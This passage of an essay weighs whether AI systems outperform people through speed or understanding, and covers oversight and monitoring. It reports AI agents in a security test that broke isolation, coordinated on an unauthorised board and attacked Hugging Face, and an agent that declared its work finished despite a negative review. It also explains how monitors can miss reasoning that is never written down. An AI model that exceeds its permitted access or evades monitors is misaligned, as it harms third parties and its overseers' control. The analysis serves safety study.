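3. The model chooses a goal, and a search looks for a sequence of moves that reaches it inside the program.
4. The harness plays the sequence in the real game one move at a time, and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

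Only the last step uses any actions. On the 25 public games, this procedure raised Claude Fable 5's score from 58.7 percent in an ordinary coding harness to 99.2 percent. The model completed all the levels with 57 percent of the actions in the human baseline.

Zeng and colleagues then took away one part of the system at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games.

| Version of the system | Score |
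|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No checking of the program against earlier moves | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Rules in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checking of predictions during play | 52.4% |

Search helps. On one game level, the version without search had a program that correctly predicted all 252 earlier moves, but it took 233 actions to finish, while the complete system took 65. So the critics are right that some of the search now happens inside the system.

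But the search can only be as good as the copy of the game. On another level of the game, the version that didn't check its predictions during play used a copy that wrongly let it refuel at the same station twice. It continued for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction and ran out of energy. More speed would not have corrected that error. The machine has to learn the rules from real moves, which the score does count.

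Results from other experiments differ on how much a machine gains from simulating the game. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public level with 41 percent fewer actions than the human baseline when it only had to describe the rules in words, though it could still write small programs. *Tycho* (2026) compared direct reasoning with three ways of maintaining a program that simulates the game. The programs added between 4 and 9 points, but for two of the three the true effect could have been zero.

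Banwait thinks the main problem is perception. When he gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a simple maze as a grid of numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions without solving it. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24. With a description of the layout as well, it needed 12, and when it could also write search programs, it needed 6. He ran each version only once, so the exact numbers mean little. The drop from 12 to 6 also shows that planning made a difference, despite his subtitle, *Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3*. But the large improvement from seeing a picture is plausible, and it has nothing to do with searching faster.

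Some of the gain may come from thinking for longer. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), Rodionov changed one instruction so that an agent would stop and report when it got stuck, and a simple script then told it to carry on. The average score rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points. The agent also used more computation, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra computation from that of the new procedure.

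### What the run costs show

If computation costs money but moves don't, cost roughly indicates how much computation happens between moves. ARC Prize published Astra's costs at each reasoning-effort setting.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
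| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |

With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored almost as well with reasoning set to "none" as at any other setting. But the "none" run was also the most expensive with that harness, so the setting evidently did not reduce the total amount of computation. We therefore can't infer from these results how much search Astra needed.

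It still costs far more to have a machine play these games than a person. The 99.9 percent run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity a person's brain uses costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. That figure is fairly compared only with the cost of the chips' electricity, and the published prices cover much more than electricity.

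But computation alone cannot explain the progress. With the official harness, GPT-5.5 spent about $10,000 to score 0.43 percent, and a few months later Astra spent about $26,000 to score 62.7 percent. Astra's score was well over a hundred times as high, for less than three times the cost. This comparison is rough because prices per token differ between models. However, earlier models could also think between moves without penalty, and they still failed to work out the rules.

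Practice is another possible explanation. The Foundation believes that companies' models had trained, on purpose or by accident, on many tasks resembling its two earlier tests. In one of them, for example, Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours without being told the code. A company could similarly generate millions of games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Outsiders don't know what Astra trained on.

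### Which people did Astra beat?

The claim that humans score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 oversimplifies the human baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* records 342 attempts at the public games, and people finished the game in only 145 of them, or 42 percent. Each game was solved by at least two people, but most people did not solve every game they tried. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 percent.

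Each level's baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Because this excludes everyone who got stuck, Astra's result is more impressive.

The testing conditions gave people a reason to save time but not moves. They had 90 minutes in total and about 20 minutes per game, and they earned an extra $5 for each game they solved, so it made sense to press a few keys quickly and see what happened. Neither people nor models were told that moves counted, but the models were under no comparable pressure to hurry. If ARC Prize had paid people to save moves, they would probably have used fewer, though perhaps not half as many.

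*DiG-bench* (2026) is a set of 70 text games with hidden rules that penalize both people and machines for mistakes. In some games, a player loses one of a few lives for a wrong answer. At least one person solved each game on the first attempt. According to Zeng and colleagues, the best model in the original tests won 71 percent of the games, but only 40 percent of those in the two hardest groups. Astra later won 19 of the 21 public games by itself, and all 21 with the Schema harness.

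### The same number of hours

RE-Bench, which the research group METR published in 2024, compared people and machines given the same amount of time on seven machine learning research problems, such as making a program run faster. Sixty-one experts made eight-hour attempts. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents.

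The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, and the time limit was set in hours, so they could use all of that speed. They took an early lead and then lost it. Losing the lead is hard to explain if speed is what makes machines win, since the agents were just as fast in the last hour as in the first. It makes more sense if they quickly found the obvious improvements and then had fewer good ideas about what to try next.

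Other tests from that period had similar results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews several of them, including PaperBench, in which agents had to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent in early 2025 scored 27 percent on a set of papers on which people scored 41 percent.

These agents are now old, and no single test has replaced RE-Bench. Newer tests use longer and less clearly defined tasks. On the five research tasks in *ResearchGym* (2026), agents stopped improving after about nine hours. But one run beat the human solution on a task from a paper that a leading conference had selected as a highlight, so the agents could sometimes produce excellent work, though not reliably.

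*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 on two questions that human teams were also working on, with six days and a budget of $3,000 for each. The agent read the literature, fixed its computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers with almost no help, but experts rejected both.

Neither time nor money seems to have been the problem. R&D World reports that the two runs cost only $1,130 and $1,235. One agent declared its project finished seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewing tool had recommended rejection. The agents could also identify some of their own faults. In its final review, one criticised "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers" in its paper but left the passage in. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent spent the whole budget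 in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours it could not use.

In these two projects, the agents did the engineering quickly and well but were poor at deciding which results were worth pursuing. That is a good example of what extra speed doesn't provide, though two projects are a small sample and nobody has published the same test with Astra.

More computation helps machines on tasks where they can easily check their progress. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that giving agents ten times as many tokens raised their performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. It also found that the longer a task takes a person, the more computation an agent needs for it.

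Agents can now keep improving for much longer in some environments. Zeng and colleagues let Astra play MazeBench, a large three-dimensional puzzle world with 256 rooms and 100 gems, for 36 hours. It collected 33 gems in about 28,000 actions. The 50 best human players spent about 37 hours on average, took about 66,000 actions and collected a median of 29 gems. Astra slightly beat their median in about the same time with fewer than half the actions, and it was still finding gems near the end. However, this was a single run, and the people were playing for fun.

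Mang, in *Humans Still Beat AI in the Long Horizon*, found that people still beat AI agents in a programming contest that originally lasted two weeks. Current agents stopped improving within 24 hours, while the best people kept improving throughout. People no longer win every long contest, but in some, a person working for two weeks still gets a better result than a fast machine does in a day.

### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős

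The limit can also be on spending. FrontierMath Erdős, a test from the research institute Epoch AI, has 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI solved 2 of them with a limit of $300 or 72 hours per problem. Across all attempts, it reportedly solved 5, at a total cost of over $220,000.

Spending more found more solutions, but at a much higher cost per solution. One run through all 68 problems costs at most $20,400 and found two solutions, at about $10,000 each. All the attempts together found five, at over $44,000 each.

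There is no matching figure for people. Erdős's problems vary greatly in difficulty, and few mathematicians would expect to solve a hard one in three days. Solving 2 out of 68 is therefore impressive compared with what a person could do on that schedule, but it is weak evidence that fast machines can work through the rest of the list, since they failed on the other 66 with the same allowance.

### One attempt or a thousand

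The number of attempts matters so much that researchers have a standard measure for it, called pass@k. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each one succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 10 percent chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, 63 percent in 100 and more than 99.9 percent in 1,000. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues raised a model's success rate on a set of software problems from 15.9 to 56 percent by letting it try each problem 250 times.

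Generating many answers only solves the problem if something can pick out the right one. Software often comes with automatic tests, and a program can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language. But 250 different diagnoses don't help a patient without a way to tell which is correct.

Reasoning models start as base models, which have mostly learned to predict text. Engineers then train them on problems with answers that a computer can check, and reward correct ones. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues questioned what models learn from this training by comparing them before and after it. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given enough attempts,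 often dozens or hundreds.

A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt, problem A | 20% | 90% |
| Chance per attempt, problem B | 1% | 0% |
| Average success with 1 attempt | 10.5% | 45% |
| Average success with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

The training makes the model much more reliable on A, but the model loses the unusual approach that occasionally solved B. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied mostly helps a model find answers it could already reach, and does not give it new abilities.

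One objection is that a model given many attempts can also get the right answer by luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23 percent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to difficult problems and found valid reasoning among them. Wen and colleagues (2025) instead counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, a trained model kept its lead over its base model even with many attempts.

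Another objection is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that its base model never solved, no matter how many attempts the base model got. These results can all be correct, because they come from different models, tasks and amounts of training. The models were also much weaker than today's, so the results don't settle what the strongest models learn.

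If Yue and colleagues are right about all reasoning models, training lets a model solve in one attempt a problem that used to take it a hundred. The model's first idea has become better, which we would call skill in a person, such as one of De Groot's chess masters. The improvement doesn't come from faster computation, since the model's chips do the same number of operations per second as before.

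With unlimited attempts, pass@k no longer measures ability, because the machine Turing described, which lists every possible proof, would eventually find any proof that exists.

### What mathematicians make of AI proofs

Some mathematicians attribute recent AI proofs partly to AI's ability to work through many problems. In January 2026, after AI had solved Erdős problem 728 with little human help, Terence Tao noted that similar results with similar proofs already existed. He suggested that AI is well suited to the many Erdős problems that nobody has studied closely, because it can try all of them systematically and some have fairly simple solutions.

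This supports the speed claim up to a point. A machine has time to spend a day on each of several hundred obscure problems, and no mathematician does. But the machine still has to find each solution, and a simple proof can be hard to think of. The failure rate is useful evidence, because if a model solves a few percent of the problems it tries, a list of its successes makes it look much more insightful than it is.

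A month later, eleven mathematicians tried to rule out memorised answers with an experiment called First Proof. They published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers secret for about a week. OpenAI tried the questions with an unreleased model and at first thought six of its answers were probably correct, but later withdrew its support for one. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said the correct AI solutions he had seen had the flavour of nineteenth-century mathematics, meaning that they relied on established techniques and lacked the newer ideas mathematicians now work with.

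Both judgements are about models that much stronger ones have since replaced. OpenAI now says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture states that if removing any one line from a network of points and lines never cuts off part of it, the network has a set of closed loops that together use each line exactly twice. OpenAI mentions the result in its article about ARC-AGI-3 but doesn't say whether anyone outside the company has checked the proof, so on that evidence alone the claim is unverified.

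Checking a proof is different from judging how insightful it is. A computer can confirm that every step of a formal proof is correct, whether the proof was the first attempt or the ten-thousandth. Whether the proof contains a good idea depends on what else mathematicians can do with it, and they may need years to find out.

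## What changes for safety when fast systems act on their own?

Norbert Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, that people can lose control of a machine no more intelligent than they are, because they may understand what it is doing only after it has done it. Four months later, the journal published a reply from Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose program had learned to play checkers. Samuel argued that a machine can only carry out human intentions. If Samuel was right, a machine that is merely fast should stay under human control, which is the reassuring reading of the claim that computers beat humans only because they are faster.

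### Criticism that comes too late

Wiener started from the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. People often inferred from this that they could step in at any time and change what the machine was doing. Wiener rejected both ideas, but his argument about control does not require the machine to be original:

1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act much faster and more precisely than people.
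2. A machine can therefore outdo people at a task without being more intelligent than they are.
3. People may need far longer to understand what the machine did than the machine needed to do it.
4. Their criticism then arrives when it is no longer of any use.

He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react. The brakes work and the driver knows how to use them, but there isn't enough time. In general, people can prevent a harm only if

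time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until nobody can undo the harm.

A stop button lets an operator act faster, but it doesn't help them notice a problem sooner. Wiener illustrated this with ataxia, a condition in which patients with healthy muscles fall over because they can't sense their body's position. Similarly, an operator with a working stop button may not know when to press it.

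Another of his examples involves hardly any speed. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Anyone can react within six months, so he fails because nobody is comparing the number of bottles with the number of buyers. Wiener said such problems arise whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

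Norbert Wiener concluded that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure we have given it the purpose we really want, "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He was most worried about machines that might learn when to launch a nuclear attack. They would have to learn from war games, because a real war that supplied enough experience would probably wipe out humanity first. If the game's scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country.

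### "A machine is not a genie"

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of Samuel's reply. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. In his view, the machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by following the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or in the idea that the human will is an illusion.

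Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two decades later, in comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later worries as an "almost paranoid obsession" and accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He had not overlooked speed, since he credited the computer in the same comments with a million times the speed of the brain.

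Samuel's own checkers program is a good test of his argument. In his 1959 article, he explains that the program judged a position by a weighted sum of its features, much as Deep Blue later did. He gave it the rules of the game and a list of features that might matter, but not how much each one mattered or even whether it was good or bad. The program worked that out by playing, and after 8 to 10 hours it could play better than he did.

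Samuel did set the direction of one feature himself, by counting it as good to have more pieces than the opponent. He noted that if he had reversed it, the program would have played give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and would have kept getting better at it.

This supports Samuel on where the goal came from. The program would never have switched to give-away checkers of its own accord. But Samuel needed the program to learn its weights because he could not have written them down himself. Wiener exaggerated when he took the program's success against Samuel as a sign that it had escaped Samuel's completely effective control, since Samuel could switch it off whenever he liked. According to University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program also never lived up to its publicity. Still, Samuel's argument about who supplied the goal does not address Wiener's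 concern, which is whether that person can foresee what the machine will do with it.

One of Samuel's early failures illustrates Wiener's warning about purposes. Samuel wanted his program to win games, but it only looked for winning positions. A player with two kings against one can nearly always win, so the program found winning positions whichever way it moved, and nothing in its scoring pushed it to finish the game. Samuel fixed this by slightly lowering a position's score for each extra move the win would take. The mistake did little harm because he could watch the program drift and then start another game.

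Later systems leave much less to the programmer than Samuel's did. Nobody gives a language model a list of features, and an agent picks its own intermediate steps. Samuel could still call those steps subsidiary intentions, but the phrase would then cover anything an agent might do to reach its goal, including things its owner would have forbidden. His principle remains true in that sense, but no longer helps anyone predict what the machine will do. It also doesn't address Wiener's point about time, which would apply equally to a machine with no intentions.

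In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener returned to Samuel's program and asked whether a creator can play a meaningful game against his own creature. He compared such a game to God's contest with the Devil in the Book of Job. Wiener wrote that if God's power has any limit, God might really lose, even though he made his opponent.

### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official explanation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The details below come from the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

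At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, such a program would sell 1,800 in the next. If trading doubled to 40,000, it would sell 3,600. Selling faster makes sense when the extra trading comes from people who want to own the contracts. But many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, whose automated systems hold contracts only briefly. They soon began passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before. This heavy trading made the program sell faster, although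 there were few real buyers left.

The E-Mini fell about 3 percent in four minutes, then another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds. The company sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, using both human traders and programs that took account of price and time, had taken it more than five hours.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat, buyers came back, and the price soon began to rise. The sell program kept running until about 2:51.

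The disruption was worse for many individual shares. Trading firms' systems had paused automatically when prices fell, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. They didn't know whether the prices were data errors, and some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Many firms withdrew. Some switched to trading by hand, but could follow only part of a market in which volume had risen nearly tenfold. With so few firms left, some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

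The company's program applied one simple rule and could not distinguish heavy trading from a plentiful supply of buyers. Because it traded so fast, this limitation was expensive. The regulators' staff published their findings nearly five months after a crash that had lasted less than half an hour, the kind of delay Wiener had in mind. Samuel could rightly reply that people chose the program and left price out of its rule, but by the time anyone realised this was a bad choice, the program had already sold billions of dollars' worth of contracts.

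The sell program was probably not the only cause. Bad news about European debt had unsettled the market all day. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official findings had not convinced everyone in the business, and others have suspected deliberate manipulation. The earlier five-hour sale is also an imperfect comparison, because the market may have been calmer then.

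### What a time horizon measures

The sell program could do only one thing, whereas today's agents can do long and varied tasks. METR, the group behind RE-Bench, measures how long those tasks can be. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and computer security. METR timed skilled professionals on most of them, had each AI agent try every task several times, and fitted a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

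One can write such a curve as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, H is the horizon and k sets how quickly success falls off with length. Suppose, for illustration, that H is 16 hours and k is 1.

| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

So an agent with a horizon of two working days might still fail one ten-minute task in a hundred. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. A failed task isn't always harmful, but someone who wants to leave an agent alone with anything important should care more about the top of this table than the middle.

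In January, METR (2026) put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It later measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May. In the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates from AISI and Anthropic put the doubling time closer to four months, which is still an eightfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay, puts growth at tenfold a year based on the data and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once training by reward takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation.

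These numbers are less exact than they look. METR earlier estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and the estimate rose by more than half when METR changed its set of tasks. In March it corrected an error that had inflated recent estimates by up to a fifth. It calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR timed were new to them, as a freelancer would be. An agent would probably do worse on a messier job, or when compared with someone who knows the project well.

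METR also warns that a time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, not how long it can act alone. Autonomy depends on what people allow. A careless user could let a weak agent run for a week, while a careful one approves every step a much stronger agent takes on a 16-hour task.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR attributes much of this to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. So some of their speed comes from knowing what to do. If an agent worked four times as fast as a person, it could do 48 hours of human work, or six working days, in 12 hours overnight, leaving people a lot to check the next day.

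### A hundred lines a minute

Porting a program means rewriting it to work in another language or on another system. Sumner's port of a program in July 2026 covered 535,496 lines of source code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Over eight-hour days, that is about 100 lines a minute.

If a line of code has about ten words, the engineer would have to read 1,000 words a minute without stopping to think, which is at least twice as fast as people read ordinary text. If a careful reviewer gets through 300 lines an hour, checking everything would take 1,785 hours, or about 223 working days, so keeping up would take 20 reviewers.

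The engineer could check a random sample. One percent of the code is 5,355 lines, which would take about 18 hours. The formula for pass@k gives the chance that the sample catches a mistake, because each place where the mistake occurs is like another attempt with a 1 percent chance of success. A habitual mistake that occurs in 300 places has a 95 percent chance of turning up, but a dangerous line that occurs only once has a 1 percent chance.

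A software port is easier to check than most work because the old program shows what the new one should do. A computer can run both on the same inputs and compare the results as fast as the agents write code. New software has no such standard, so someone has to decide what counts as correct.

Review can also fall behind at much lower speeds. He and colleagues studied review in July 2026 at a firm whose code output had doubled. If the reviewers at such a firm had only just been keeping up before, and nothing else changed, they would fall another day behind each working day, and would be 20 days behind after 20 working days. They could keep up by spending half as long on each change, but they would then understand each one less well. Either way the inequality gets harder to satisfy, because people notice problems later when changes wait in a queue and are more likely to miss them when they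 read in a hurry.

### Three days in July

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their computer-security skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Carrying out the attack, discovering it and explaining it took very different amounts of time.

| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | The agents attack | 0 to 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
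| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation | 46 |

Hugging Face may have noticed the attack before it said so publicly. OpenAI's delay is more worrying because the company was running the agents, yet it didn't connect them to the attack until a week afterward.

In its August report, METR counted about 1,200 agents. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

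The board was hard to follow more because there were so many agents than because any one of them was fast. Each agent sent fewer than 60 messages on average, which a talkative office worker can send in a day, but a person who spent a minute on each message would need about 146 working days to read them all. The attack also lasted up to three days, which is ample time for a person to shut down a test, so speed does not seem to have been the main problem.

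The agents needed some grasp of their situation to use their speed and numbers as they did. If METR is right, they treated the scoring as something they could investigate, and recognised that the information might be outside the test. Brute force alone would not have led them to look there. Their grasp was partial at best, since they either didn't realise that nobody wanted them to attack a real company, or realised it and went ahead. METR's judgement about their aims is also tentative, because a model's account of what it is doing can be wrong, as Claude's was when it explained how it added 36 and 59.

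I think the agents' understanding mattered most, because this kind of attack could not have happened without it, and their numbers came second. Their speed still made the attack worse. At a tenth of their pace, they might have needed most of a month, and Hugging Face or OpenAI would probably have noticed the attack before it ended.

Samuel's description fits the case quite well. Someone gave the agents the goal of doing well on a test, and finding out how the scoring worked was a subsidiary intention. But this did little to reassure Hugging Face, which had no part in setting the goal.

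### Does the rest of the world slow machines down?

The best-known case against expecting fast machines to change everything quickly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The paper distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use them. Computers may speed up invention, but adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change. Factory owners, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they first had to redesign their factories and the way people worked in them.

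Organisations are especially slow to adopt new systems where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital has to test a new system, train its staff and decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. Some delays are physical. A clinical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however fast a computer analyses the results, and the developers of driverless cars had to collect experience gradually on real roads.

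This is a good reason to doubt that a system that thinks a thousand times faster will change medicine a thousand times faster, but it is weaker where competition rewards speed. Trading firms automated quickly because being first made money, and regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares only after the crash. They did so within about five weeks, which Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite as evidence that institutions adapt.

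The Hugging Face attack is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Institutions can refuse to adopt a system, but Hugging Face had not adopted these agents, which were only taking a test. Slow adoption can protect a hospital from buying a bad product, but it can't stop an agent from reaching the hospital's computers over the internet. However, Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend ordinary engineering safeguards, such as giving a program only the access it needs and using devices that stop it automatically when it crosses a limit. These can work without a person approving each step.

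### Machines that watch machines

The five-second pause in 2010 was a safeguard of this kind. It stopped trading faster than any person could have, without anyone first having to work out why prices were falling. It worked partly because prices are easy to measure and a short pause does little harm.

Monitoring an agent is harder, because the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on the circumstances. Deleting a file, for example, may be what the user wanted. The monitor therefore usually has to be an AI model too, and it will make mistakes. Suppose agents take a million actions, 100 of them dangerous, and the monitor catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones but also flags 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. It will raise about 5,095 alarms, of which only 95 will be for dangerous actions. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 53 working days to check them all.

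People are then too slow again, unless the monitor can act by itself. It could pause an agent at every alarm until a second, more careful monitor had checked the case, and pass only the worst cases to a person. This would mean about 5,000 unnecessary pauses, which is tolerable if each lasts a few seconds and does no harm. But pauses can do harm when many systems pause at once. In 2010, each trading firm had a good reason to pause its own system, but when many did so together, the market in individual shares stopped working. Agents that run a power station or a hospital ward also need a safe state to pause in before they can be paused automatically.

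A monitor may also share the weaknesses of the agent it watches. If the same company trained both in much the same way, the monitor may miss the same errors as the agent. A second monitor of the same kind would add little protection, whereas a simple rule that blocks all connections to outside computers would not depend on either model.

Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, which helps less if the model can do a lot without writing anything. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The same forecasters had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes at the end of the decade. The estimate is rough, because Astra solved nearly all the tasks it was tested on, and it isn't comparable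 with METR's time horizons. Still, an agent might write nothing down while working out a plan that would take a person half an hour, so monitors have to watch what it does as well as what it writes.

### Four kinds of system

Speed and grasp require different safeguards. Here, a system is fast if it can do serious harm before a person could understand what it is doing. It has grasp if it can predict how people and other systems will respond and change its plans accordingly. Most real systems fall somewhere in between.

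| | Little grasp of the situation | Good grasp of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | Wiener's bottle factory: regular inspection | An agent that drafts a contract over several days: approval of important steps |
| **Fast** | The 2010 sell program: automatic limits | The agents that attacked Hugging Face: restricted access, and monitoring at their own pace |

The bottle factory needs someone to count the unsold bottles every month. The counts must be frequent enough to catch harm before it builds up, and whoever does them must be allowed to stop production. It also helps to ask whether the factory still serves its purpose, since checking only that the machines are running well would reveal nothing wrong.

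Inspection would come too late for the sell program, so its owner has to set limits beforehand. A minimum price or a maximum number of contracts per minute would have slowed the sale without anyone having to understand the market at 2:45 p.m. The program would not have searched for a way around the limit. The hard part is foreseeing which limits matter and how one firm's limits will interact with everyone else's.

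People already have experience supervising slow, capable workers. For example, a company lets one employee prepare a large payment and has another approve it. The same arrangement suits a slow, capable agent if the reviewer has time to read its work and knows enough to disagree. An agent that understands its reviewer may learn which explanations get approval, so the reviewer should check some of the facts independently.

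A fast system that understands its situation well makes each of these safeguards less reliable. It can act between inspections, find an action that a fixed limit doesn't cover, and produce more explanations than anyone can read. The first protection is therefore to use software the system cannot change to restrict what it can reach, including other agents. The second is to add monitors that work at its pace and can stop it, preferably built differently from the system they watch. People should make the irreversible decisions, and the system should have to wait for their answer, however long that takes.
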